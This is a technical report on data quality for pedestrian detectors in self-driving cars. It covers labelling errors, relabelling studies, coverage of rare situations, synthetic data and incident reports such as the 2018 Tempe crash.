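Tabulating metadata covers the whole dataset at once, but only for the facts that somebody recorded about each image. The counts have to be crossed with each other. In the example of the public dataset and the team's own camera, separate totals for source and for pedestrians would look perfectly balanced, and only a table that crosses the two would show the shortcut. Crossing weather, city and hour could show that every wet street is in one city.

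Clustering can find patterns that nobody recorded. A trained network turns each image into a list of numbers, called its learned features, before it produces an answer. Developers can group images with similar numbers and look at some from each group. One group might consist of images taken through a dirty lens. However, a lack of visible groups is only weak evidence that no pattern exists. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, a classifier could recover patients' sensitive attributes from the learned features, although a standard plot of those features in a few dimensions showed no such pattern.

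Scoring each subgroup separately measures the gaps directly, but the team first needs subgroup labels. *No Pedestrian Left Behind* (2026), a project on traffic lights that adapt to slower pedestrians, found no labels for children, older people or wheelchair users in widely used datasets such as PIE and JAAD. It used BGVP, the only public dataset it found with labels for all three. *PMMA* (2026), a later dataset, labels nine categories of pedestrian, including people with wheelchairs, walkers and canes, but all its labelled images come from three videos. The team would probably have to label several hundred children and wheelchair users in its own test images.

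Finally, the team can train a small classifier to predict which source each image came from. If the two sources are equally large, random guessing is right half the time. If the classifier is right 99% of the time, the sources look different enough for the detector to tell them apart too. That is harmless if pedestrians are equally common in both sources, but here they are nine times as common in one. The best remedy is to collect many more pedestrians with the team's own camera. The team could also balance the table by leaving out images, but it would lose most of its data.

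### Whether a good test makes inspection unnecessary

Tests revealed most of these faults. A geographic split exposed the memorised maps, X-rays from other hospitals exposed weak pneumonia models, and separate scores exposed the gap for children. A sceptic could therefore argue that a company does not need to look closely at its training data if it tests on fresh drives, recorded with its own camera in the city where it plans to operate and labelled by independent people.

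Such a test would catch the shortcut in the example, because every image would come from the team's own camera. It would also measure how often the detector fails, which inspection cannot do. Inspection alone can also wrongly suggest that a detector will fail. SMIRK's training images contained no children, but the system detected nearly all the simulated children within 80 metres.

A team needs to understand its data to know whether a test is good. The original nuScenes split was suitable for testing vehicle detection but not map drawing, and a team could not have learned this from the score of 72.7. New data may also contain the same shortcut as the old data, so *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* warns that tests on external images may not be enough. For example, a detector might rely on the stripes of a zebra crossing to recognise people. It would do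 well in a second city with similar crossings and still miss someone crossing between parked cars.

New drives also record few people from small groups. If 3% of labelled pedestrians are children, roughly their share in the study by Li and colleagues, a team needs to label about 20,000 pedestrians to obtain 600 children. The team will collect enough children only if it already suspects a gap.

Inspection is therefore most valuable before the test, when it can still change what the team measures. It also takes relatively little time, since reading a protocol and cross-tabulating a few columns of metadata takes days at most. None of these studies compares detectors from teams that did and did not inspect their data, so the number of missed pedestrians that inspection prevents is unknown.

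## How much labelling errors matter

*Effect of Annotation Errors on Drone Detection with YOLOv3* (Koksal, Ince and Alatan, 2020) cites a 2017 paper in which Rolnick and colleagues argue that deep networks cope well with wrong labels as long as a noisier training set is also larger. If this held for perception systems, money would be better spent on many basic labels than on a few precise ones, because the cost of annotation rises so steeply with quality.

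Rolnick and colleagues studied networks that sort whole images into classes, where the only possible labelling error is a wrong class. Labels for a detector can also leave out an object's box or put it in the wrong place. Each of these errors can be random, as when a tired annotator skips one pedestrian in fifty, or systematic, as when an instruction leads every annotator to skip people on scooters.

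### What training does with an unlabelled pedestrian

*Multispectral Pedestrian Detection via Simultaneous Detection and Segmentation* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2018) describes a typical training procedure for a detector that combines images from an ordinary camera and a thermal camera.

1. The detector considers many candidate boxes of different sizes all over the image.
2. The training program compares each candidate with the labelled boxes. A candidate that overlaps one of them by more than 0.5 (intersection over union) becomes an example of a pedestrian. Every other candidate becomes an example of background.
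3. The program draws 120 candidates at random from each image, about five of background for each pedestrian.
4. It adjusts the network to move the scores of the pedestrian examples towards 1 and those of the background examples towards 0.

If an annotator has overlooked a person, training treats even a candidate that fits that person perfectly as background. The usual penalty for a background example with score p is −ln(1 − p). If the detector gives the overlooked person a score of 0.95, the penalty is 3.0, compared with 0.05 if the person had a label. Training therefore penalises the detector most for its most confident correct detections of overlooked people. The random draw reduces this effect because it often leaves out the candidates around the overlooked person.

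A badly placed box can have the same effect. Suppose a distant pedestrian measures 20 by 50 pixels and the annotator has drawn a loose box of 30 by 75 around them. A candidate box that fits the pedestrian exactly has an overlap with the label of 1,000 ÷ 2,250, or 0.44. Training then treats that candidate as background and looser ones as pedestrians.

A short calculation shows why the pattern of the errors matters. Take a group of pedestrians who look alike to the network, and let q be the share of them without labels. If training draws all of them equally often, the average penalty is

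L(p) = −(1 − q) ln p − q ln(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 1 − q. If a quarter of all pedestrians lack labels at random, the network learns to give pedestrians a score of about 0.75 instead of nearly 1. Background still scores close to 0, so the developers can recover most detections by lowering the cut-off. If all wheelchair users lack labels and the network can tell them apart from other people, q is 1 for that group and their score falls to 0. No cut-off can recover them, and more data labelled in the same way only confirms the mistake.

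### Experiments with noisy labels

Koksal and colleagues tested this difference by adding errors to the training labels of a drone detector for thermal video. They then set each detector's cut-off to allow 2.4 false alarms per minute and measured its hit rate, the share of drones it found.

| Training labels | Hit rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 97.5% |
| 25% of boxes missing at random | 97.2% |
| 25% missing in runs of consecutive frames | 90.8% |
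| 50% missing in runs of consecutive frames | 56.0% |
| Boxes shifted at random, typically by 1.5 pixels | 92.4% |
| Boxes shifted at random, typically by 10% of the drone's size | 87.8% |
| 25% extra boxes in random places | 94.1% |

With a quarter of the boxes missing at random, the researchers had to lower the cut-off from 0.50 to 0.40, as the calculation would suggest, but the detector lost almost no performance. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so the remaining labels still showed the drone in every pose. Removing the same number of boxes from runs of consecutive frames eliminated some poses from the training set altogether. The exact figures do not apply to pedestrians, because the drones were small and each frame contained at most one. Koksal and colleagues also cite a 2019 experiment on KITTI by Chadwick and Newman, in which removing half the boxes lowered average precision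 from 0.629 to 0.518.

The experiment most favourable to noisy labels is on person detection. In *Weakly Supervised Dataset Collection for Robust Person Detection*, Minoguchi, Okayama and colleagues (2020) trained a detector on a million boxes from social-media photographs, then trained it further on the Caltech Pedestrian dataset and measured its miss rate. They moved varying shares of the million boxes off the people they marked. With 30% of the boxes moved, the miss rate rose only from 23.86% to 24.81%, but with all of them moved it reached 38.62%. The rise at 30% may be partly chance, because the miss rate was lower at 50% than at 40%.

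Two years earlier, Li, Song and colleagues had found much greater harm from real errors. They relabelled 7,601 training images from KAIST, a dataset of paired colour and thermal street images, and trained the same detector on the old and the new labels. The new labels cut the miss rate from 11.63% to 7.45%. On night images, the miss rate fell by more than half, mostly because the new boxes fitted better. A common fault in the old labels was an oversized box around a small person.

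The two results are compatible. Minoguchi and colleagues corrupted boxes at random, and only in the first phase of training, so later training on the Caltech labels could correct much of what the network had learned. The KAIST errors followed a pattern and were in the only pedestrian labels the detector trained on.

### Four datasets labelled again

Errors in test labels also affect measured performance. Li, Song and colleagues report that replacing KAIST's test labels with improved ones changed miss rates by more than 15 percentage points. In the largest check of this kind, *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (September 2026), Penquitt, Klees and colleagues relabelled four widely used datasets: KITTI and Cityscapes, which show streets, and COCO and Pascal VOC, which contain everyday photographs.

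Annotators in India did 5,000 hours of commissioned work, at €4.50 an hour, split into small tasks. For each class of object, three people in turn looked through an image and put a point on every example not yet marked. Two people then drew or corrected a box around each point, and at least 11 people voted on its class. Experts removed duplicate boxes. For the Cityscapes training images, the annotators kept the original boxes and only added missing ones.

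The table compares the old labels with the new ones and gives errors as a percentage of the original number of boxes. The first figure in each pair counts every error where more than half the votes agreed on the class. The second counts only objects at least 40 pixels high with at least 80% agreement.

| Dataset | Change in labelled objects | Missing boxes | Misplaced boxes | Wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
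| KITTI | +60.0% | 57.4% / 2.4% | 18.1% / 5.5% | 2.6% / 1.2% |
| COCO | +40.0% | 44.1% / 7.3% | 21.0% / 9.5% | 0.7% / 0.3% |
| Pascal VOC | +8.6% | 11.6% / 2.4% | 7.0% / 4.1% | 0.2% / 0.1% |
| Cityscapes | +5.1% | 8.4% / 3.6% | 3.8% / 2.1% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

Missing boxes are the most common error in all four datasets when all objects are included. Under the stricter criteria, misplaced boxes are more common than missing ones in every dataset except Cityscapes.

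KITTI's figure falls from 57.4% to 2.4% mainly because most of its missing labels belong to small, usually distant objects. The new labels include 22,710 objects with no box in the original. Only 1,179 of these are at least 40 pixels high, and requiring 80% agreement reduces the number to 961.

Many of the omissions were also deliberate. About 71% of the 22,710 missing boxes lie in "don't care" regions, where KITTI's makers chose not to label individual objects. Excluding these regions from training avoids most of the harm, but a team that does not know about them trains its detector to treat everyone inside them as background.

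Neither percentage measures danger well, because the higher one includes many cars too far away to matter and the lower one excludes some people who are close enough to matter. With KITTI's camera, whose focal length is about 720 pixels, a child one metre tall is 40 pixels high at 18 metres. Feifel and colleagues calculated that automatic braking at 30 km/h needs about 22 metres, so the lower percentage would leave out a small child at that distance.

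The increase also varied by class. Relabelling raised the number of labelled pedestrians in KITTI by 64%, but the number of labelled people in Cityscapes rose by only 0.6% in the training images and 4.1% in the validation images. Most of the objects added to Cityscapes were cars and bicycles. Experts who searched 600 KITTI images for every visible object found that the original labels missed 41.5% of the objects and the new labels still missed 11.6%.

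### Changed scores, mostly stable rankings

Penquitt and colleagues then scored six existing detectors against both sets of labels. On COCO and Pascal VOC, most scores fell by a few points, and only detectors ranked next to each other swapped places. The old labels would have been enough on these two datasets just to identify the best detector.

KITTI is an exception. The average precision of RT-DETR, which the researchers had trained on the original KITTI labels, fell from 78.5 to 27.3 out of 100. Grounding DINO finds objects that a user names in words and was not trained on KITTI's labels. Its score rose from 29.2 to 39.4, which moved it from fourth place to first, probably because some of the detections counted as false alarms were real objects that had not been labelled.

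Small objects cannot explain all of this, because on large objects alone RT-DETR fell from 80.2 to 44.4, while Grounding DINO rose from 36.2 to 67.5. KITTI has no published labelling rules, so the researchers had to write their own. The old and new labels probably follow different conventions for classes or boxes, and RT-DETR had learned the old ones. Part of its drop may therefore come from the change in conventions rather than from missed objects.

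In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained three detectors on the new labels and compared them with the same models trained on the old ones. On Cityscapes, training on the new labels raised scores by 0.4 to 1.5 points against the new test labels, and one detector also gained 0.7 points against the old ones. On KITTI, it raised scores by 27.5 to 34.1 points against the new test labels but lowered them by 36.3 to 44.0 points against the old ones. Each KITTI detector did best on the kind of labels it was trained on, so determining which training labels are better there would require a third set of labels or a different task.

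The results show that a score can be wrong by a wide margin. The researchers did not measure braking or crashes, and their results cannot be used to calculate how many pedestrians a system would miss on the road.

### Whether software can find the errors

Relabelling everything is expensive, so researchers have written programs that pick out suspicious labels for a person to check. Most of these programs run a detector on the images and look for places where its output differs from the labels. The programs had performed well on errors that researchers planted to test them. Penquitt and colleagues tested them on the real errors their team had found.

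Checking every disagreement would uncover nearly all the errors, but only 0.4% to 2% of the flagged boxes would be real errors. A simple alternative is to check the disagreements in which the detector is most confident. On Cityscapes, at the best compromise between finding errors and avoiding false alarms, 28% of the boxes this method flagged were real errors, and it found 44% of all errors. Three published methods (ObjectLab, MetaDetect and loss inspection) did worse overall on all four datasets, finding between 14% and 41% of the errors. When only large, clear errors counted, MetaDetect did best on three of the datasets, but it still found fewer than half of those errors.

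The likely reason is that annotators and detectors have trouble with the same objects. Deleting boxes at random to simulate labelling errors removes many large, obvious cars, which a detector easily finds. Real annotators mostly miss objects that are small or partly hidden, and detectors often miss those too.

These programs still save time. *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found that at least 18% of KITTI's pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurate. By checking only what the programs flagged, people could correct hundreds of errors in less time than it takes to draw the boxes. But even the best methods missed up to 66% of the errors, so a dataset with few flagged boxes can still contain errors.

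### Where labelling errors arise

Two studies from November 2025, both led by researchers at Chalmers University of Technology, examine how companies organise annotation work to find the causes of labelling errors. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad et al., 2025) describes 18 types of error. *RE for AI in Practice* (2025), by largely the same team, examines annotation requirements, the written rules for what to label and how. Each study reports 19 interviews with 20 people from six companies and four research institutes. The participant lists are identical, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

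The 18 types fall into three groups:

- **Completeness** has six types, including missing attributes, neglected rare cases and poorly synchronised sensors.
- **Accuracy** has five, including wrong classes, bad boxes and insufficient guidance.
- **Consistency** has seven, including disagreement between annotators, ambiguous instructions and poor hand-offs between companies.

Several entries, such as a missing feedback loop and a lack of common standards, are more causes of errors than errors. The list is still useful for finding out why a label is wrong. Four industry experts reviewed it, and one compared it to the catalogues of failure modes that safety engineers already use. The list cannot show which errors are most common, because the researchers counted how often people mentioned a problem, not how often it occurred in a dataset.

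Many of the labelling errors in the examples come from the instructions. One interviewee's team used a list of classes from the United States without trams, so an annotator who followed it correctly would mislabel every tram. Other annotators did not know whether a person on a scooter counted as a relevant pedestrian, or whether a construction worker was a pedestrian at all. Car makers often pass their requirements through several suppliers, and the annotators may never learn what the labels are for. A perception expert at an annotation company thought annotators should not have to read 140 pages of guidelines.

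Labelling rules also change during a project. A customer may ask for a new property after annotators have finished some batches, and unless annotators correct those batches, the same kind of object has different labels in different parts of the dataset. Tight budgets also lead to errors. One team halved its manual reviews, and wrong classes got through in the unchecked data. An interviewee estimated that fixing errors caused by tight budgets cost three times as much as labelling properly the first time.

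A faulty instruction affects every annotator who follows it, so it mostly causes systematic errors. Schnitzer and colleagues want to eliminate this kind of error from the driverless train's labels.

### Agreement between annotators and soft labels

Companies often have two people label the same images and measure how far they agree. A raw percentage can be flattering, so many use Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

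κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two annotators sort people into "pedestrian" and "rider", and each chooses "pedestrian" 90% of the time, they would agree on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of the people by chance alone. If they actually agree on 94%, kappa is only (0.94 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.67. A low kappa points to unclear rules or difficult images, but a high kappa does not prove the labels right, because two annotators who follow the same bad rule can agree perfectly.

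Annotators sometimes disagree because the image itself is ambiguous. A dark shape beside a parked van may be a person or a bin, and no guideline can settle which. A soft label keeps the disagreement by recording the share of votes for each answer. If 8 of 11 annotators choose "pedestrian" and 3 choose "rider", the soft label is 0.73 for "pedestrian" and 0.27 for "rider", while an ordinary label would record only "pedestrian".

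More votes make a soft label more precise but take longer. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, the 95% confidence interval for the probability that a box contained a pedestrian was on average 0.41 wide with 11 votes and 0.24 wide with about 48. The time per box rose from 38 to 125 seconds. Penquitt and colleagues therefore collected extra votes mainly for doubtful objects.

The way annotators are asked also affects their answers. The annotators saw a suggested class for each box, which could sway their votes. In Pascal VOC, the suggested class's share of the vote was 7 percentage points higher than when annotators saw no suggestion, and for kitchen objects in COCO it was 17 points higher. KITTI showed no such bias.

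Training on soft labels has so far brought only small and mixed gains. Soft labels may be more useful for deciding what counts as a miss. If four of 11 people see a pedestrian in a dark shape, a majority vote leaves it unlabelled and training treats it as background. A soft label records the four votes, so a cautious team can exclude the shape from the background examples or require the car to slow down for it.

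### Automatic labelling

Many developers now let a model draw the first set of boxes. Some use foundation models, which have learned from very large and varied collections and can label new kinds of images without further training. This makes annotation much cheaper, and there is good evidence that it works for the first phase of training. Minoguchi and colleagues used an older detector to label 8.7 million people in photographs, with a simple filter to remove bad boxes. In a sample of 1,000, only 62% of the boxes were of high quality and 7% contained no person. Even so, the quantity of boxes made up for their quality in this case. A detector that trained first on these boxes and then on Caltech Pedestrian missed 20.55% of pedestrians, while one that started with the hand-drawn boxes of EuroCity Persons missed 26.92%.

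Automatic labels are riskier when they serve as the final standard for training or testing. Grounding DINO, the kind of model developers use for labelling, found too few small objects in all four datasets that Penquitt and colleagues relabelled. If it labelled a training set, many distant pedestrians would be labelled as background. If it also labelled the test set, a perception system could miss such pedestrians and still score well. Newer models may find more of them, but when the same model labels both sets, the test cannot reveal the objects that model left out.

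Human review of automatic labels helps less than one might expect. One interviewee in Saeeda and colleagues' study described annotators who trusted their tools too much and approved the automatic labels. A reviewer who sees only the model's boxes can reject a bad one, but nothing prompts them to look for a person the model missed. It is safer for annotators to label at least the test images before they see the model's output. Comparing their labels with the model's then gives an estimate of what the model overlooks.

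### What an audit of labels can establish

Suppose a team draws 600 boxes at random from a supplier's delivery, has an independent annotator check them and finds 12 errors. The observed error rate is 12 ÷ 600, or 2%. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, gives the range of true rates that fit this result:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.02, n = 600 and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the range is about 1.1% to 3.5%. In a delivery of 200,000 boxes, between 2,300 and 6,900 are probably wrong. The delivery would meet a contract limit of 5% errors but not a limit of 1%.

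The team should also look at what the 12 errors have in common. If they have nothing in common, more data may reduce their effect. If nine of them are people on scooters labelled "rider", the instructions are probably at fault, and the team should check every scooter in the delivery, because half of them could have the wrong class even when the overall error rate is 2%.

Checking a sample of labelled boxes cannot reveal objects that were never labelled. In a random sample of 200 of KITTI's original labels, an expert found only five (2.5%) with a definitely wrong class. In the search of 600 whole images, however, 41.5% of visible objects had no label.

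An audit therefore needs a second sample, of whole images, in which reviewers look for everything the instructions say to label. The number of images matters more than the number of objects, because a single image of a crowded square can contain fifty omissions with the same cause. Reviewers miss people too, but if two of them work separately, the overlap between their lists can be used to estimate how many both missed. If one finds 60 unlabelled pedestrians, the other finds 50, and 40 are on both lists, the estimated total is 60 × 50 ÷ 40, or 75. Together they have found 70, so about five remain. The true number is probably higher, because a pedestrian who is hard for one reviewer to see is usually hard for the other.

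## Whether a dataset can cover rare situations

An audit can correct a dataset's labels, but it cannot add a situation that nobody recorded. A rare situation lies inside the operational design domain but occurs so seldom that ordinary collection yields few or no examples. Two such situations are a loose horse on a motorway slip road and a motorcyclist lying in the lane after a fall.

Risk depends on severity as well as frequency. Abrecht and colleagues point out that standard training accounts only for frequency, because every example counts equally. If fallen motorcyclists appear in 10 of a million images, training barely penalizes a network that gets all 10 wrong. Developers can repeat those images or give them more weight, but this may make the network worse at ordinary scenes.

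### How far a team has to drive

Suppose a situation occurs once per 100,000 km on average. If it is equally likely on every kilometre and occurrences are independent, the chance that a collection of d kilometres contains no example is

P(none) = e^(−d/100,000)

If a situation occurs on average once every 100,000 km, a 100,000 km collection has about a 37% chance of missing it. Reducing that chance to 5% would require 300,000 km of driving. Research datasets are much smaller. The 53 hours of video behind EuroCity Persons amount to about 1,600 km at an average of 30 km/h, which gives a 1.6% chance of recording the situation.

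Testing takes far more examples. A detector that fails in a share p of encounters has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of getting through n independent encounters without a failure. For a failure rate of 1%, this chance first drops below 5% at n = 299. A team that sees no failure in 299 encounters can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%. At one encounter per 100,000 km, 299 encounters take about 30 million km of driving. One car driving 400 km a day would need more than 200 years, and a hundred cars would need about two.

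A single failure raises the requirement from 299 encounters to 473. Even a detector with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 encounters without a failure.

These figures assume, among other things, that the situation is equally likely everywhere and at all times, but floods follow storms and school buses run on school days. A team that drives 100,000 km in a dry summer will almost certainly record no floods, whatever the yearly average.

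Encounters also have to be independent. In a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes seven of its cars driving between cones into freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May 2026. If several of them passed the same cones, those failures are closer to one encounter than to several. Statisticians allow for such clusters with an effective sample size:

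effective n = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of encounters in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between them, from 0 for unrelated encounters to 1 for identical ones. If 299 encounters come in clusters of about ten with a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to about 54 independent encounters. If the system handled all of them correctly, that would show a failure rate below roughly 5%, not 1%. Consecutive video frames are an extreme case, because a hundred frames of one fallen motorcyclist count as one encounter.

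The result also applies to only one version of the detector. After retraining, the team can run the new version on the old recordings, but they are no longer a fair test if the team used them for training. The result also depends on someone noticing every failure, so a count of zero failures means little if the team's triggers do not respond to the kind of person the detector overlooks.

Rare situations are common as a group. Suppose there are 1,000 different kinds, each occurring once per 100,000 km. A car will meet one of them every 100 km on average. A 100,000 km collection will contain about 632 kinds and miss 368, and doubling the distance will still leave about 135 missing. Abrecht and colleagues warn that a team cannot neglect the rare events in a heavy-tailed distribution like this one.

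A team can use the Good–Turing formula to estimate the chance that the next rare event will be of a new kind, even without knowing which kinds are missing from its data. The estimate is the number of kinds recorded exactly once divided by the number of events recorded. In this example, about 368 of 1,000 events would be the only ones of their kind, so the estimate is 37%. But the estimate depends on how finely people divide events into kinds. If they file every obstacle under "debris", it will be low even if the detector's training data contain no mattresses.

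### Three measures of coverage

The simplest measure is a count for each condition, such as 20,000 images at night and 5,000 in rain. For the driverless train, Schnitzer and colleagues list six conditions that the track detector must withstand: sensor noise, difficult lighting, dirt or defects on the lens, bad weather, partly hidden objects and geometric distortions of the image. They require a minimum score for each:

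P(Dᵢ) ≥ vᵢ for every condition i

P(Dᵢ) is the detector's score on images of condition i, and the experts set the minimum score vᵢ according to how likely and how severe the condition is. Real images of some conditions are scarce, so the team would make images of those conditions by altering ordinary ones, for example by changing the brightness. Each condition is tested separately, so a detector could pass the tests for fog and for a dirty lens and still fail when both occur together.

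Counting combinations of conditions addresses this problem, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Suppose a team describes each scene by five levels of light, four kinds of weather, six road types, eight kinds of road user and three degrees of concealment. That gives 5 × 4 × 6 × 8 × 3 = 2,880 combinations. If the team wanted 299 test encounters for each, it would need about 861,000 in total.

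Software testers often settle for covering every pair of values. The eight kinds of road user and six road types form 48 pairs, and each scene in this scheme contains only one of those pairs, so the team needs at least 48 scenes. A well-chosen set of about that size can cover all 263 pairs of values, because each scene contains ten pairs.

This greatly reduces the number of scenes needed if two conditions are enough to cause a failure. It works less well if a failure takes three, such as when a detector misses wheelchair users only at night and in rain. The five factors produce 1,294 three-way combinations, and 48 scenes can include at most 480 of them, so at least 63% would be missing. Covering all of them would take at least 240 scenes.

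The third measure uses a network's learned features, the list of numbers into which it turns each image. For a new image x, the team finds the closest training image:

distance(x) = smallest value of ‖f(x) − f(xᵢ)‖ over all training images xᵢ

Here f is the list of features. Coverage is the share of images from the road whose distance is below a chosen limit. This measure needs no table of conditions, so it can flag an odd image that fits none of the team's categories.

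Distance predicts failure poorly, however. For example, the network that SMIRK uses to reject unfamiliar images discarded many correct detections of the construction worker. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If a network has learned to ignore wheelchairs, it may give a wheelchair user almost the same features as an empty pavement, so the image will seem well covered.

None of these measures reliably reveals a factor that nobody listed. In 2025, for example, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety tested the automatic brakes of three ordinary cars at night, and two of them mostly failed to stop for a dummy wearing reflective strips like those on road workers' clothing. A team could fill all 2,880 cells of its table without recording any reflective strips, because the table has no column for clothing. Feature distance would help only if someone wearing the strips appeared in the images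 from the road and the strips produced unusual features in the network. Even then, a person would have to look at the image and work out what was unusual.

Abrecht and colleagues recommend recording in many real situations so that details nobody specified enter the data by chance. Schnitzer and colleagues require teams to search for unknown weaknesses and test the detector on what the search finds. They acknowledge that a team can hardly show that its list of conditions is complete.

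### Finding or staging the scenes

A team that knows where a rare situation occurs can collect data there. Abbaspour and colleagues describe collection as a series of decisions, in which the team chooses each drive to fill as many gaps as possible in as few kilometres as possible. For example, if 80% of all occurrences fall within 2% of driving, such as certain streets on school mornings, the situation is 40 times as frequent there as in driving overall. The team would meet it every 2,500 km instead of every 100,000 km, and could collect 299 encounters in about 750,000 km. But the remaining 20% of occurrences may look different, and the method does not work for situations nobody has thought of.

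A large fleet can search what its cars have already recorded, which is the purpose of a data flywheel. Waymo's cars have driven 271.3 million miles (about 437 million km) without a driver. If a situation arises once per 100,000 km on its streets, they have met it around 4,400 times, which is plenty for both training and testing. They would have met a once-per-10-million-km situation only about 44 times. For a company of this size, the difficulty with moderately rare situations is recognising them in the recordings, whereas a small developer may have no recordings of them.

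*CODA* (2022) contains 1,500 scenes with unusual objects, such as animals and obstacles on the road, found by searching three existing driving datasets. On these scenes, standard detectors trained on large driving datasets reached a mean average recall of at most 12.8%. This score averages recall over increasingly strict requirements for how closely the predicted and true boxes must overlap. The low recall was partly predictable, because many of the objects belong to classes the detectors had no training labels for. The result is also four years old, and detectors trained on images and text together may do better. It still shows that a detector can do well on common road users but find very few other objects.

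The newer *WOD-E2E* (2025), from Waymo, contains about 12 hours of driving in situations that make up less than 0.03% of everyday driving. If that is a share of driving time, a team recording at random would need about 40,000 hours to collect as much. Human raters scored possible paths through each scene, and a model earns up to 10 points for a path close to one they rated highly. *Poutine* (2025), the winner of Waymo's contest on this dataset, scored 7.99. The score measures where the car plans to go, so a model could score well without recognising the unusual object, or recognise it and still plan badly. Neither dataset can establish a failure rate for a particular kind of situation, because each contains only a few examples of most kinds.

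Staged scenes can provide enough examples of a rare situation. On a closed track, a team can send a dummy out from behind a parked van 299 times without endangering anyone. It can also change one factor at a time, which is how the effect of the reflective strips was found. But 299 runs with the same dummy on the same track are far from independent. Abrecht and colleagues prefer varied real-world recordings because a test track lacks the accidental details that might confuse a detector. Staging is therefore better for finding out whether a suspected factor matters than for estimating how often the detector will fail in town.

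The remaining option is to keep the car out of the situation. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove on. That day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo began using weather-related controls and the cars' maps to exclude times and places with a raised risk of floods on faster roads, while it developed a final remedy. Narrowing the operational design domain takes effect immediately and needs no new images, but it depends on good forecasts and works poorly for hazards that can appear anywhere, such as a fallen motorcyclist.

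### Simulated and generated scenes

Synthetic data comes from a simulation or a generative model. Simulators work well for dangerous scenes that a team can describe. The Adver-City dataset, which Abbaspour and colleagues discuss, uses the driving simulator CARLA to recreate hazardous road layouts from real accident reports, and it includes glare and heavy fog. However, a simulator can show only the objects and behaviour its developers have modelled.

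Generative world models are networks that learn from video how scenes look and change, then generate new scenes. A developer can use a recording of a street to generate the same street in snow. Abbaspour and colleagues list NVIDIA's Cosmos and OpenAI's Sora 2 as examples of these models. *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (2025), by researchers at NVIDIA, reports that adding generated driving videos to the training data improved lane detection, object detection and driving decisions, and reduced the problems caused by rare conditions.

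That is encouraging evidence for using generated scenes in training, but it does not make them a safe substitute for real test images. The generative model has also learned from recordings in which rare situations are rare, so it may draw a convincing wet street but an implausible fallen motorcyclist. The image can also fail to match its label, for instance if the model leaves out a distant pedestrian it was supposed to draw.

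The difference between synthetic and real data is known as the reality gap. Schnitzer and colleagues address it in their train study, because railway accidents supply too few real images. They propose two tests but do not run them. The first compares the track detector's scores on real and synthetic images:

|P(real) − P(synthetic)| ≤ ε

The team again sets the limit ε in advance. Schnitzer and colleagues think this test is not enough on its own because the result depends heavily on which images the team compares.

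The second test looks inside the network. Each artificial neuron responds to an image with a number, its activation. The team records the activations in chosen layers for both sets of images and measures how far the two distributions differ:

Δ(activations on real images, activations on synthetic images) ≤ ε₂

Suppose one neuron responds strongly to 40% of the real images and 65% of the synthetic ones. If many neurons show a similar difference, the network is probably reacting to something artificial, such as unnaturally sharp edges, and the synthetic images are questionable. As in the label experiment, the two sets must otherwise be alike, because a difference in weather, for example, could also explain the result.

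Passing both tests still leaves much unproved. A detector can score equally well on real and synthetic images while making different mistakes, for example on snow-covered tracks in the real images and at tunnel exits in the synthetic ones. Similar activations show that the network responds to both sets in much the same way, but they do not show that the synthetic images are realistic. If a simulator gave every child the proportions of an adult and the network ignored proportions, the activations would still match.

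The greatest difficulty is that both tests need real images, and teams use synthetic data for rare situations because they have almost no real images of them. They will therefore mostly compare real and synthetic images of ordinary scenes. Agreement between them on sunny tracks is weak evidence about a simulated landslide. Schnitzer and colleagues do not claim that these tests are sufficient.

A sensible compromise is to train on synthetic scenes and save the few real ones for the final test. Even 59 independent real encounters without a failure would support a modest claim about the real world: with 95% confidence, the failure rate is below 5%.

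### What the incident reports point to

If missing data often caused dangerous behaviour, we might expect official reports on driverless cars to mention it. The table lists the apparent causes in six cases, based on the record.

| Case | Training data | Other software | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal crash in Tempe, 2018 | Not identified as a cause | Path prediction and a delay before braking | Distracted operator and poor supervision |
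| School buses, autumn 2025 | Not mentioned | Prediction of other road users and a rule about giving way | No fault named |
| School bus in Austin, 12 January 2026 | Not mentioned | Still under investigation | Wrong answer from a remote worker |
| Child in Santa Monica, 23 January 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Flooded road, April 2026 | Not mentioned | The car slowed but did not stop | Interim limits on where and when cars drive |
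| Freeway construction, April and May 2026 | Possible, because cars failed to recognise some zones | Wrong priority among hazards | Extra controls formed part of the remedy |

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the class changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it did not predict that she would walk into the car's path. It was also not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Once the software detected the emergency, it delayed braking for one second, which Uber had programmed it to do to avoid reacting to false alarms.

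The car's operator was looking at her phone, and the NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators. More training images of people pushing bicycles at night might have helped the software classify the pedestrian more consistently. But software that kept track of the pedestrian's position could have braked without identifying her.

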